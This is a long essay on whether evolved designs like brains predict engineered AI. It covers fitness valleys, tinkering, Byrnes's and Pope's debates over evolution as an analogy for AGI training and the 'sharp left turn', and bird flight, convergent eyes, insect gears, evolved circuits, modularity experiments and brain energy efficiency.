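Larger populations aren't always more likely to cross a valley. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, found that populations of intermediate size are the least likely to cross, because they are too big for harmful mutations to spread by luck and too small for much tunnelling. Splitting a population can speed up the crossing. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, modelled groups linked by migration, where the first group to cross can spread its improved genotype to the others. The speed-up is large only if each group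 is small enough for the harmful mutation to take it over. A change of conditions can also help, since a form that is currently worse may do better under the new conditions. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* (2023) discusses switching selection back and forth in laboratory experiments for this reason.

So evolution can sometimes pass through a worse design. But tunnelling works best for huge populations of microbes and valleys one or two mutations wide. Large animals are far fewer and breed slowly, and a wheel is presumably many mutations away from a leg. If evolution were to reach a wheel, it would more likely do so through parts that were already useful for something else.

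### Tinkering, and having to grow

François Jacob, a French biologist and Nobel laureate, described that route in "Evolution and Tinkering", published in *Science* in 1977, where he compared evolution to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job. A tinkerer uses whatever is lying around, without knowing in advance what will come of the work, and might make a roulette wheel from an old bicycle wheel. The lungs of land animals, for example, began as part of the gullet in fish that lived in stagnant water. These fish swallowed air, which favoured those with a larger surface inside the gullet.

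Jacob argued that engineers working on the same problem tend to arrive at much the same design, while tinkerers arrive at different ones because each starts with different scraps. This matters for inferences from brains to AI, because if evolution built the brain by tinkering, some of its structure reflects what happened to be available. Jacob thought the brain was built this way, and compared the growth of the neocortex on top of older brain structures to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart. Heyes and others now reject the picture of a new cortex sitting on an old brain, so that example has held up less well than the general idea.

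Organisms also have to assemble, feed and repair themselves, which limits the designs open to evolution. An embryo has to stay alive at every stage, and its heart starts beating before the chambers have formed. An animal can't have a design that no embryo can grow, even if the design would work well once finished.

The genome's small size is another limit. Byrnes (2021) notes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex alone has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons. That is at most one bit of genome for every 12,500 connections, so genes can't specify an adult's wiring one connection at a time. They can specify how the brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding, and experience has to supply most of the rest.

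### What engineers inherit

Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can make one part in anticipation of another, change several at once, learn from a single test and decide which changes are worth trying. The programmer then puts the code online for others to copy, but when a snake lineage evolves a better venom, foxes get nothing from it. Bacteria are a partial exception because they can pick up genes from other species.

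Engineers can also reach a better design by way of worse ones, if someone funds the work. A company may spend years on prototypes that don't work, and no animal lineage could survive a run of failures like that. But engineers seldom start from nothing. Processors that Intel sells today still run instructions it defined for a chip in 1978, because customers want to keep using their old software. Most of the world's railways use a track width that George Stephenson adopted from the horse-drawn coal wagons of north-east England. In trials for a British royal commission in the 1840s, trains on a much wider track performed better, but far more miles of the narrower track already existed, and it became the standard.

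Engineers can get stuck with a worse design for decades even when they know about a better one. The economic historian Paul David described how many factory owners adopted electricity by first replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor, keeping the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, but that meant changing the factory's layout, and owners with serviceable old buildings had little reason to do it.

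In such cases engineering looks much like tinkering. Still, owners could see the better layout, and newcomers could build it without starting from the old one. Natural selection can't work from a plan for a better animal.

### Gradient descent between the two

Gradient descent changes each weight w to

w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

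Like selection, this procedure is local. It uses only the slope at the network's current position, so if a much better arrangement of weights lies beyond a region of higher error, the formula does not direct the search towards it.

Mutations occur at random, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction of every step. In a network with n weights, the share of a random step that lies along the best direction averages about √(2/(πn)). For a billion weights that is roughly 1/40,000, and half the time the step makes things worse. Calculating the best direction takes only about as much computation as running the network a few times, whereas testing the billion weights separately would take a billion runs. Selection partly compensates by testing a whole population at once, but the only feedback is which variants reproduced, not which gene to change or how.

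A half-trained network can also be useless for weeks with no penalty beyond the computing used. Training therefore avoids evolution's harshest condition, that every intermediate must survive and reproduce, although it still favours steps that reduce the error immediately. Each step uses a small random sample of the data, and this randomness can help the network out of dips in the error landscape, much as chance can move a small population across a valley of low fitness. In a network with a billion weights, a point is a true dead end only if moving in any of a billion directions fails to reduce the error, so dead ends may be rarer than a picture of hills and valleys suggests.

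When training does get stuck, people can enlarge the network, change the data or the measure of error, or start over with a different layout. AI systems increasingly help them do this. People can plan these changes with some foresight, which gradient descent lacks.

Solutions also move between networks far more easily than between species. Anyone with a network's weights can copy it perfectly. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope describes less obvious ways to reuse what networks have learned. Researchers can train copies of one model on separate tasks, record how each copy's weights changed, and add the changes to the original weights to get a model that is good at several of the tasks. They can also join the front part of one network to the back part of another without further training. Pope remarks that nobody could do this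 with two rockets, and it wouldn't work with two animals either.

Like evolution, gradient descent has to build from what is available, in this case the operations its engineers supplied. Byrnes gives the example of a network that needs a memory but wasn't given one. Training may build a makeshift memory out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip the network runs on has real memory. Byrnes expected such improvised parts to run many orders of magnitude slower than ones designed by people, but didn't measure the difference. A commenter on the essay disagreed and guessed, also without measuring, that a well-chosen layout could run almost any useful procedure with much less than a tenfold loss.

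### Will people make AGI the way evolution made brains?

Some writers on AI safety treat evolution as a model of how AGI will come about. Byrnes breaks this model into three claims. First, people will run an automatic outer search, such as gradient descent, which finds an inner program. Second, the outer search will do most of the design work, so people won't be able to say how the inner program functions. Third, the finished inner program will be the AGI by itself and won't need the outer search to keep running, just as a person can answer a question without further natural selection. Byrnes expects AGI may fit two of these claims but not all three.

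Byrnes argues partly from history. People who wanted flapping machines studied birds and aerodynamics, built things and tested them, rather than breeding generations of machines. The Wright brothers also took ideas from soaring birds. People invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves, without an automatic search over possible algorithms.

The essay also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automatic search suits programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm is simple in principle but takes a lot of compute to run. If each trial means training a would-be AGI for months, an automatic search for learning algorithms would get too few trials to design one from scratch. It could only adjust a few settings in an algorithm that people had already written.

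Byrnes therefore prefers a different comparison, in which evolution corresponds to the engineers and the human genome to the code they write to build and train a network. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to what the trained network does.

The strongest reply came from commenters who thought Byrnes had defined "learning algorithm" too narrowly. GPT-3 could read an article and then answer questions about it, or pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody wrote a procedure for this; gradient descent found one while training the model to predict text. One commenter added that machine learning already relies on enormous automatic searches, unlike aircraft design, so the history of flapping machines is a poor precedent. Byrnes conceded that outside comparisons "only go so far", but didn't think learning from the input would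 be enough for AGI unless the weights kept changing during use.

Another commenter cited a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search over learning rules rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method. Byrnes answered that the researchers had deliberately included the method among the options, and that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of the program, with people writing the rest. This is a fair answer about that experiment, but it doesn't address the point about GPT-3, where the search set 175 billion weights.

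Events since then have strengthened the commenters' case. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but warned that this might soon be out of date. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, as The Decoder reported. People wrote the learning algorithms behind such models, as Byrnes predicted, but they didn't write down how to find the disproof. People now seem to design the learning procedure, while gradient descent produces most of what the system can do.

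### Selection and learning within a lifetime

Pope's contrast between the two kinds of learning concerns the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, in which evolution worked slowly for ages and then people's abilities increased rapidly within a few thousand generations. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that this jump had a cause that AI training lacks.

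An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes are passed on. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. That makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the gene pool updates once. Human culture then began to pass some of this learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture preserved what people had learned, and no sudden improvement in the brain was needed.

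Pope thinks AI developers have no such reserve of wasted learning. They put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the weights, rather than doing millions of small runs, deleting each trained network and keeping only a slight change to the code. Researchers have tried methods with an inner and an outer loop, but only on a small scale. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner loop as on the outer, and later work got about the same results with almost all of the inner loop removed.

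Pope's essay on Yudkowsky's interview, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, explains the comparison behind this:

| Role | In a person | In an AI system | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code | Selection; engineers |
| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections in the brain | Weights | Learning within a lifetime; gradient descent |
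| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations, the numbers passing through the network | The stored knowledge and the current input |

Natural selection acts almost entirely on the genome, and it changes the knowledge stored in a brain only through the genome. Gradient descent directly changes the knowledge stored in a neural network, so its closest biological counterpart is a child's learning rather than evolution.

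Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted some of these distinctions but not the conclusion. Pope's rule sets evolution aside once we know the cause of an event and know that AI lacks it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) argues that this rule would exclude most historical comparisons. He adds that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely expect AI to develop more gradually too, so the actual history must count as some evidence. Pope replied that an observation is evidence for a general tendency only if it would have been less likely without one. He argued that, with or without such a tendency, a jump was bound to happen once culture began to save learning that had previously been lost.

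Pope's logic is sound, but it depends on knowing the cause, and other critics doubted that anyone does. Many animals learn from their parents, yet none of them built a civilisation. Pope answered that animals pass on a roughly fixed amount of knowledge, so each generation gets a head start but knowledge doesn't accumulate. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why accumulation began when it did.

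Byrnes returned to the subject in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agreeing with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons. But Byrnes thought Pope's account was incomplete, because human progress requires people to judge which ideas make sense and build on those, as well as to pass ideas on. Natural selection works without such judgment because it runs an extraordinary number of trials. An AI that could judge ideas well and retain its conclusions might advance very fast for reasons unrelated to evolution.

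Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who plans the human brain 100,000 years ago so that people will have many descendants. Ev gives them a liking for sweet food and tests the design in Africa. Returning today, Ev finds ice cream and birth control. Ev planned ahead but was still surprised, because people had changed their own surroundings. Similarly, engineers who write a learning algorithm can foresee how it learns much better than what it will learn.

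Training has also changed since Pope wrote. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, so a model can do a lot of work between updates. The interval between updates therefore looks more like a lifetime between rounds of selection. The resemblance is limited, because each update changes the same weights that produced the reasoning, and the next attempt starts from the updated weights rather than from scratch.

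### What carries over to trained systems

The wheels objection starts from the premise that the brain is evolved and AGI would be engineered. This is too simple, because experience shapes much of a brain and gradient descent shapes much of a network. How strongly the objection applies to a feature of the brain therefore depends on where that feature came from.

The brain's inherited features, such as its regions and the main pathways between them, correspond to the layout that engineers choose for an AI. Here the objection applies in full, because a blind search produced the brain's layout and people with foresight produced the AI's. The brain's learned features correspond to trained weights, and for these the objection is weaker because engineers don't design the weights directly. Both the learned features and the weights develop through many small adjustments to experience, although nobody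 has shown that the brain's adjustments amount to gradient descent. DragonGod's evidence for ensemble intelligence includes both inherited and learned features, but the circuits that form through long practice at chess or the piano are a better guide to trained networks than the inherited plan of the cortex is.

The claim that engineers can reach designs that evolution missed also needs qualifying. If general intelligence has a compact form that people can write down, engineers can skip the intermediate forms, as cartwrights did. If only training can find that form, the search is local again and might settle on an ensemble, as evolution may have done. Training would search under easier conditions than evolution did, and people could restart it from many different places, but the example of the wheel doesn't show that it would find the compact form.

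The other form of the objection, that evolution and engineers work under different conditions, applies almost as well to AI training. An artificial network doesn't have to grow from an embryo, feed itself or fit its starting instructions into a gigabyte. But brains and artificial networks may share some conditions. Long connections in a brain delay signals and take up room, which could be one reason why the brain's modules have few connections between them. Moving data between chips also takes time and energy.

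Byrnes rejects evolution as a model for building AGI but still reasons from the brain to AGI. The essay lists several brain systems that learn in different ways, including the cerebellum and the hippocampus. Byrnes expects most or all of them to have counterparts in AGI because each is there for "sensible and important design reasons". The example of the wheel casts doubt on this inference, which holds for a system that the task requires but fails for one that exists only because brains have to grow or because evolution reused an available part.

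## Do evolution and engineers solve the same problem in the same way?

Wheels are an awkward test of whether evolution and engineers arrive at the same solutions, because animals and cart builders may not have had the same problem. Flight is a better test, because birds and aircraft both have to support their weight in the air and push forward against drag.

### Birds and aircraft

Birds and aircraft both stay up by means of wings. A wing moving through the air pushes some of it down, and the air pushes the wing up. In level flight this upward force, called lift, equals the weight W:

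W = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wings and C is a number that depends on their shape and angle. The formula is the same for feathers and aluminium. An airliner carries roughly a hundred times as much weight per square metre of wing as a gull, so at a similar C it has to fly about ten times as fast in air of the same density. A curved cross-section raises C, and both birds and aircraft have one. Nuber and Stein (2025), in *Biological Engineering*, note that Leonardo da Vinci had already recorded the importance of the curve in 1505, in his notes on bird flight.

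A bird gets both lift and thrust from flapping its wings, while an aircraft gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from a propeller or jet. The forum essay *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* adds that birds' wings have feathers, fold in the middle and are made of meat and bone.

Aircraft are far larger and faster than birds, but as Nuber and Stein point out, fixed-wing aircraft are still poor at hovering and manoeuvring. Small drones with flapping wings are more precise and use less energy, so flapping can be useful even when propellers are available. Someone who studied birds in 1850 would have been right to predict that aircraft would have curved wings, wrong to predict that large aircraft would flap them, and partly right to predict that small drones would.

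### If AGI were easy, what would the brain look like?

Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), used flight to attack a common argument that AGI must be far off. According to this argument, the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood, and evolution took a very long time to produce it, so engineers will need a long time too. (The essay is about "transformative AI", which also includes some powerful but narrower systems.)

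A sceptic in the late 1800s could have made the same case against flying machines. Nobody understood how buzzards soared for miles without flapping, or how birds stayed stable, yet the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Kokotajlo guessed that an engine's power-to-weight ratio had mattered most, and then had a research assistant collect figures for engines of the period. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. On this reading, the Wrights' insights and wind-tunnel tests determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. For AI, the corresponding variables would be the size of a network and the length of its training.

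The main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough to match its abilities. Kokotajlo writes that even then "my brain would still look the way it does", because the simple design would make survival and reproduction too difficult. A brain ten times as large would need about 200 watts, roughly twice what a resting adult's whole body uses, and getting it through the birth canal would be even harder. A childhood ten times as long would leave more time to be killed by predators or accidents. Selection would therefore favour instincts and specialised modules that produced the same abilities with a smaller brain and less experience. Finding them would take little extra effort, since evolution was already testing millions of individuals. Some of the brain's machinery may also serve purposes other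 than ability, since a brain that started as a blank slate might be highly capable but have no interest in having children.

If this is right, the brain would be complicated whether or not a simple AGI is possible, so its complexity is almost no evidence either way. DragonGod's case for ensemble intelligence has the same problem, because these reasons explain the brain's specialised modules as well as its general untidiness. Anyone who argues from a feature of the brain would then have to show both that AGI needs the feature and that engineers won't get it soon after they can build large enough networks.

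Kokotajlo applies this to data efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. A good argument would go beyond observing that people learn from less data than AI systems do. It would explain why an AI that learns slowly couldn't run a company or design new chips, and why making networks larger won't make them learn fast enough. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument and approves of its form, but isn't persuaded by it. Someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that flight control would take decades to work out, and both arguments would have been wrong.

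The thought experiment removes one reason to expect AGI to be complicated, but gives no reason to expect it to be simple. The essay's phrase "almost zero evidence" goes a little too far. Evolution would have added modules whether or not intelligence required them, but perhaps fewer if it didn't. The engine data are weaker support, since they cover one invention and omit many engines for which the assistant found no figures. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and asks for a wider survey of machines with biological counterparts, to see whether flight was typical.

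### Did aviation pioneers copy birds?

People who study brains often dislike the common refrain that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola, LeCun and 24 colleagues give two replies. The first is that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. Otto Lilienthal, who built and flew gliders in the 1890s, wrote a book called *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The second is that aircraft designers don't aim at bird-level flight, while a major goal of AI is human-level intelligence. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds closely.

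The history is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute. The Wrights got ideas from birds, but their aircraft had no feathers and didn't flap. A designer can learn a great deal from an evolved example and still build something with a different structure.

The point about goals is better, though it depends on how we define the goal. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from a real beaver's. For a goal like that, the animal is the best guide. But AGI only has to do well at the tasks people can do, by whatever means. Even bird-like agility doesn't require a bird's body, since small drones with four propellers can hover and fly between trees.

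George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, finds it ironic that people cite aircraft that don't flap as a reason to ignore biology. He writes that people got the idea that flight doesn't require flapping by watching eagles soar on rising air. Eagles fly both with and without flapping, so a careful observer could have learned from birds alone that flapping was optional.

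George also describes a cartoon in which a flight researcher ignores birds, writes down a mathematical objective for flight and ends up with a catapult. A catapult is useful and sometimes better than flying, but it isn't "real flight". George thought the AI of 2017 was similar. A network that played the video game Breakout at "human level" did badly after a change as small as adjusting the screen's brightness.

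The argument depends on what "real flight" means. If it means staying up and steering, birds show what a catapult lacks, and an aircraft still qualifies. If it means flying the way birds do, aircraft don't qualify, and by the same standard AGI would have to work like a brain by definition. George's own criteria for human-level performance are learning from few examples, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling new tasks. These criteria concern results, so a machine could meet all of them without resembling a brain. The brain is therefore more useful for deciding what AGI has to do than for predicting how it will do it.

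### Eyes and gears

Evolution has sometimes solved the same problem twice, so we can compare evolved solutions with each other as well as with engineered ones. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera eyes separately. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had, at most, simple patches or cups of light-sensitive cells. Both kinds of eye have a single chamber, an iris that controls the light, a lens and a retina. Under water, the front surface of an eye hardly bends light, so the lens has to do nearly all the focusing. Fish and octopuses both have ball-shaped lenses that bend light most strongly at the centre and less towards the edge, which reduces the blur that a uniform ball would produce.

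Physics explains much of this agreement, because there are few ways to form an image. A small hole, a lens or a curved mirror can do it. Animals have eyes of all three kinds, including the pinhole eyes of the nautilus and the mirror eyes of scallops, and engineers have used all three methods in cameras or telescopes.

Vertebrate and octopus retinas are wired differently. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their fibres leave from the back. Engineers have used both arrangements, with the wiring in front of the light-sensitive layer in older camera sensors and behind it in many newer ones. The two kinds of eye did not evolve entirely independently, because both lineages inherited the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same genes for building eyes.

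Evolution has produced gears, though until 2013 they seemed to exist only in engineered machines. Burrows and Sutton (2013), in *Interacting gears synchronise propulsive leg movements in a jumping insect*, filmed young planthoppers called *Issus*, which jump by kicking with both hind legs at once. If one leg moves early, the insect spins. A curved strip of 10 to 12 teeth near the top of each hind leg meshes with the strip on the other leg, so the leg that moves first pushes the other into motion. According to the University of Cambridge, the legs move within 30 millionths of a second of each other, which is closer than nerve signals could achieve.

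The insect's two gears have the same number of teeth, as engineers would choose for parts that have to turn at the same speed. Each tooth also has a rounded corner at its base, which in machines makes it less likely to shear off. But engineers usually give gear teeth a curve called an involute, which keeps the contact constant as two round gears turn about their centres. The insect's teeth are hooked, and its gears aren't perfectly round and don't turn about their centres. Burrows and Sutton measured each strip of teeth at up to 400 micrometres long, on a curve with a radius of about 200 micrometres, so it covers less than a third of a circle. *Issus* therefore has gears but no wheels, and its nerves and blood vessels don't get twisted.

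Some of the difference in tooth shape may come from engineers' tools. In *Gears on an insect's leg*, Sutton told National Geographic that the hooked tooth could be a prototype for fast one-way gears "not constrained by the machining techniques of the 18th century".

The planthopper loses its gears when it becomes an adult, yet adults jump even better. They keep their legs moving together through friction between parts nearer the body. Burrows and Sutton suggest that a young insect can replace a broken gear tooth at its next moult, while an adult could not. *A Miniature Jumping Robot Using Froghopper’s Direction-Changing Concept* (2025) describes a robot that used gears to synchronise its legs in an earlier version and now uses a body made of four linked bars. Gears are therefore only one way to keep the legs moving together, which a straight jump requires. The planthopper may not be unique,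 though. *Completely engaged three-dimensional mandibular gear-like structures in the adult horned beetles* (2019) reports larger gear-like parts in beetles' jaws, which stay engaged in both directions throughout adult life.

### Keeping the task and changing the search

When two finished designs differ, it is hard to tell whether the search process or the conditions caused the difference. Experiments can help because researchers can set the task and control the search.

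In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a real chip. The chip was a grid of simple logic cells, and a string of bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits. The task was to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The cells react in billionths of a second, but one cycle of even the higher tone lasts about a hundred thousand times as long. An engineer would normally add a clock or timing components to bridge that gap, but Thompson provided neither. Thompson's program loaded 50 random configurations onto the chip one by one, scored each by how differently its output responded to the two tones, and bred the next generation from the best, with mutations.

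The program produced a working circuit after about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. Only about a third of the cells contributed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably acted through the power supply or through electrical interference, which engineers normally try to prevent. The circuit was reliable only over the range of about 10°C it was exposed to during the experiment, and it did worse on another part of the same chip. The scoring had not rewarded reliability in other conditions. This was one circuit for one small task, so it doesn't show what such a search usually produces.

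NASA's Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006, needed an antenna that would fit into a space about 15 centimetres high and wide and work at two frequencies, near 7.2 and 8.5 gigahertz. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and their colleagues evolved one that looked like a mangled paper clip. Their program represented each candidate as instructions for building and bending wires. A simulator calculated how well each antenna would perform, and the best ones served as parents for new candidates.

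A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna, with four wires wound into a helix. The team reported that two evolved antennas working together were 93% efficient, compared with 38% for two conventional ones, and that the evolved design took about three person-months of work instead of five. When the mission's orbit changed, the team evolved a replacement in about a month. The same physics applies to both antennas, but they look nothing alike, partly because people prefer shapes they can analyse. The comparison includes only one contractor's design, which is a small sample of what engineers can do.

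Thompson's circuit and the antenna suggest that when people leave the details of a design to an automatic search, as they do with gradient descent, the layout may look strange even if the task and the physics are familiar.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon went further in 2005, in "Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs", by changing a single condition on purpose. They evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to compute

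(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution produced circuits that worked but had tangled wiring. When it switched between the two every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate module for each XOR and another part that combined the results. After a switch, a few changes to the wiring were enough.

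The task can be split into parts in both versions of the experiment, but only the changing goal led to a design that split the same way. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) recounts that with a fixed goal, even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules. That paper tested the idea on bacteria and found that species from more changeable environments tend to have more modular chemical networks.

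Changing goals don't always produce modularity, however. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes a model with alternating targets in which modularity never evolved, even when only half of the features took part in the contest. Clune, Mouret and Lipson point out in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the right way, or often enough.

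Clune and colleagues found that modules can also evolve with a fixed goal if selection penalises connections. Their networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether a pattern of interest appeared on both the left and the right. In one set of 50 trials, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another, it also favoured networks with less total wiring, though wiring counted only a quarter of the time. They measured modularity as Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The results after 25,000 generations were as follows:

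| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and less wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from a follow-up that began with networks that already gave only correct answers. The researchers also searched for good networks of every kind and found many that were non-modular but still made no errors. That explains why selection for correct answers alone didn't produce modules. Penalizing wiring increased modularity, though by less, even in a task that needed information from all the pixels at once.

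The networks were tiny, and other simulations have produced modules under other conditions. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modules evolve when mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when they add one. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) reports that they also evolve when a single genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of a body. So nobody can tell from the brain's modules alone which of these conditions produced them.

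Wiring is a good candidate, because several studies suggest that nervous systems keep the total length of their connections close to a minimum. If that is why the brain has modules, the same reason applies to AI systems only where their own connections carry a penalty. Connections do carry one in computer chips, and another research group, following up on an early version of Clune and colleagues' paper, found that penalizing connections made evolved chip designs modular too. In an artificial network that runs on one chip, the distance between two units usually carries no penalty unless the designers add one.

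### Designs near a physical limit

Physics limits both evolution and engineers, so an evolved design that comes close to a physical limit shows engineers how little room for improvement is left. In a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Yudkowsky writes that ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient. Engineers should therefore not expect to do much better at the same energy conversion. ATP synthase is over 1.5 billion years old, and an organism's whole energy supply depends on it, so it has had both the time and the selection pressure to improve.

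But a limit on efficiency doesn't determine a machine's parts. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel remarks that power plants also come near the thermodynamic limit for heat engines. They do so with boilers and turbines. Predicting the structure of an efficient machine requires showing that only one kind of structure gets near the limit.

People disagree about whether the brain is near a limit at all. The usual yardstick is Landauer's limit, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least

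kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Yudkowsky puts the brain at about half a million times worse than the limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, thinks the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that a reliable bit needs roughly fifty times the minimum energy, and that a signal needs further energy for each nanometre of wire it crosses. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, work with analogue signals, and multiplying two numbers to 8-bit precision that way takes about 100,000 charged particles. By these estimates, the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses about the same, while the whole brain uses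 10 watts (others say 20). If brains are that efficient, Cannell concludes, AGI will have to be brain-like, because brains are "what economically efficient intelligence looks like".

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using no more than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue method would use about 6,000, nearly 19,000 times as much. The essay argues that Cannell's practical obstacles may be real but are limits of engineering, not thermodynamics. In the discussion that followed, Cannell replied that the claim had always been about conventional computers,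 which give off the energy of each bit as heat, and agreed to say so more carefully.

Physicists' opinions seem to differ in the same way. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. David Wolpert, who works on the thermodynamics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the brain's enormous energy use is a reason to presume it is highly optimised. Both can be right, because selection may have made neurons almost as efficient as neurons can be, even if they are far from the best that physics allows.

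Even if Cannell's narrower claim holds, AGI doesn't have to resemble a brain, because engineers can use more energy. In the comments on the essay, Cannell estimated that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model on about a megawatt, if people knew how to train one. That is a kilowatt per copy, about a hundred times what a brain uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each copy's electricity would cost less than $900 a year, far below a human wage. Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that birds fly further per calorie, but an aircraft gets from New York to London faster and can burn cheap fuel. A third doubted that "brain-like" would mean much. Future chips may process data where they store it, as synapses do, but that wouldn't make them similar to brains overall, just as having wings doesn't make a fighter jet similar to a sparrow.

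### How often do their solutions match?

These cases can't show how often evolution and engineers reach the same solution, because people picked them for being striking. Wheels are a famous example because animals lack them, and insect gears made the news because nobody expected them. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the problems before looking at the solutions, and decide in advance what counts as the same problem and what counts as a match. Nuber and Stein make a related complaint about engineers who borrow from biology, and recommend comparing many organisms instead of relying on isolated case studies.

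The biologist Steven Vogel made one of the broadest comparisons in *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998). Vogel found wide differences between what organisms grow and what people build:

| | Organisms | People's machines and buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mostly wet composites, hardly any metal | Mostly dry, with a lot of metal |
| Shapes | Curved surfaces, few right angles | Flat surfaces and right angles |
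| Response to a load | Often bend | Usually stay stiff |
| Engines | Muscles that shorten, at one temperature | Engines that spin, often driven by heat |
| Size of the factory | Smaller than the product (cells build whales) | Usually larger than the product |

Vogel saw each column as a set of choices that support each other. Metal suits stiff, flat structures, for instance, and muscle suits joints that bend back and forth. So taking one part out of its column seldom works, and Vogel found surprisingly few inventions that people had clearly copied from nature. One was Velcro, whose inventor got the idea from burrs. But Vogel chose these examples too, and other people have been more impressed by the similarities. In *On the Origin of Samples*, Yampolskiy (2016) lists springs, gears, compasses and digital codes among evolved designs, and argues that in general nobody can tell from a product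 alone whether evolution or an engineer made it.

Julian Vincent and colleagues came closest to counting how often evolution and engineers solve problems the same way, in "Biomimetics: its practice and theory" (2006). They compared how organisms resolve conflicts between two requirements, such as strength and low weight, with the standard solutions listed in TRIZ, a Soviet method based on patents. Their framework covers 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions, according to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV* (2026). The biological and technical principles overlapped by only 12%. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that engineers relied on energy about 60% of the time and organisms about 5%, with organisms depending more on structure.

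That 12% measures ways of resolving conflicts, not finished designs, and it depends on how the researchers chose and sorted the biological examples, so it isn't the rate at which a feature of the brain will turn up in AI. But it is evidence against the view that evolution and engineers share their principles and differ only in the details.

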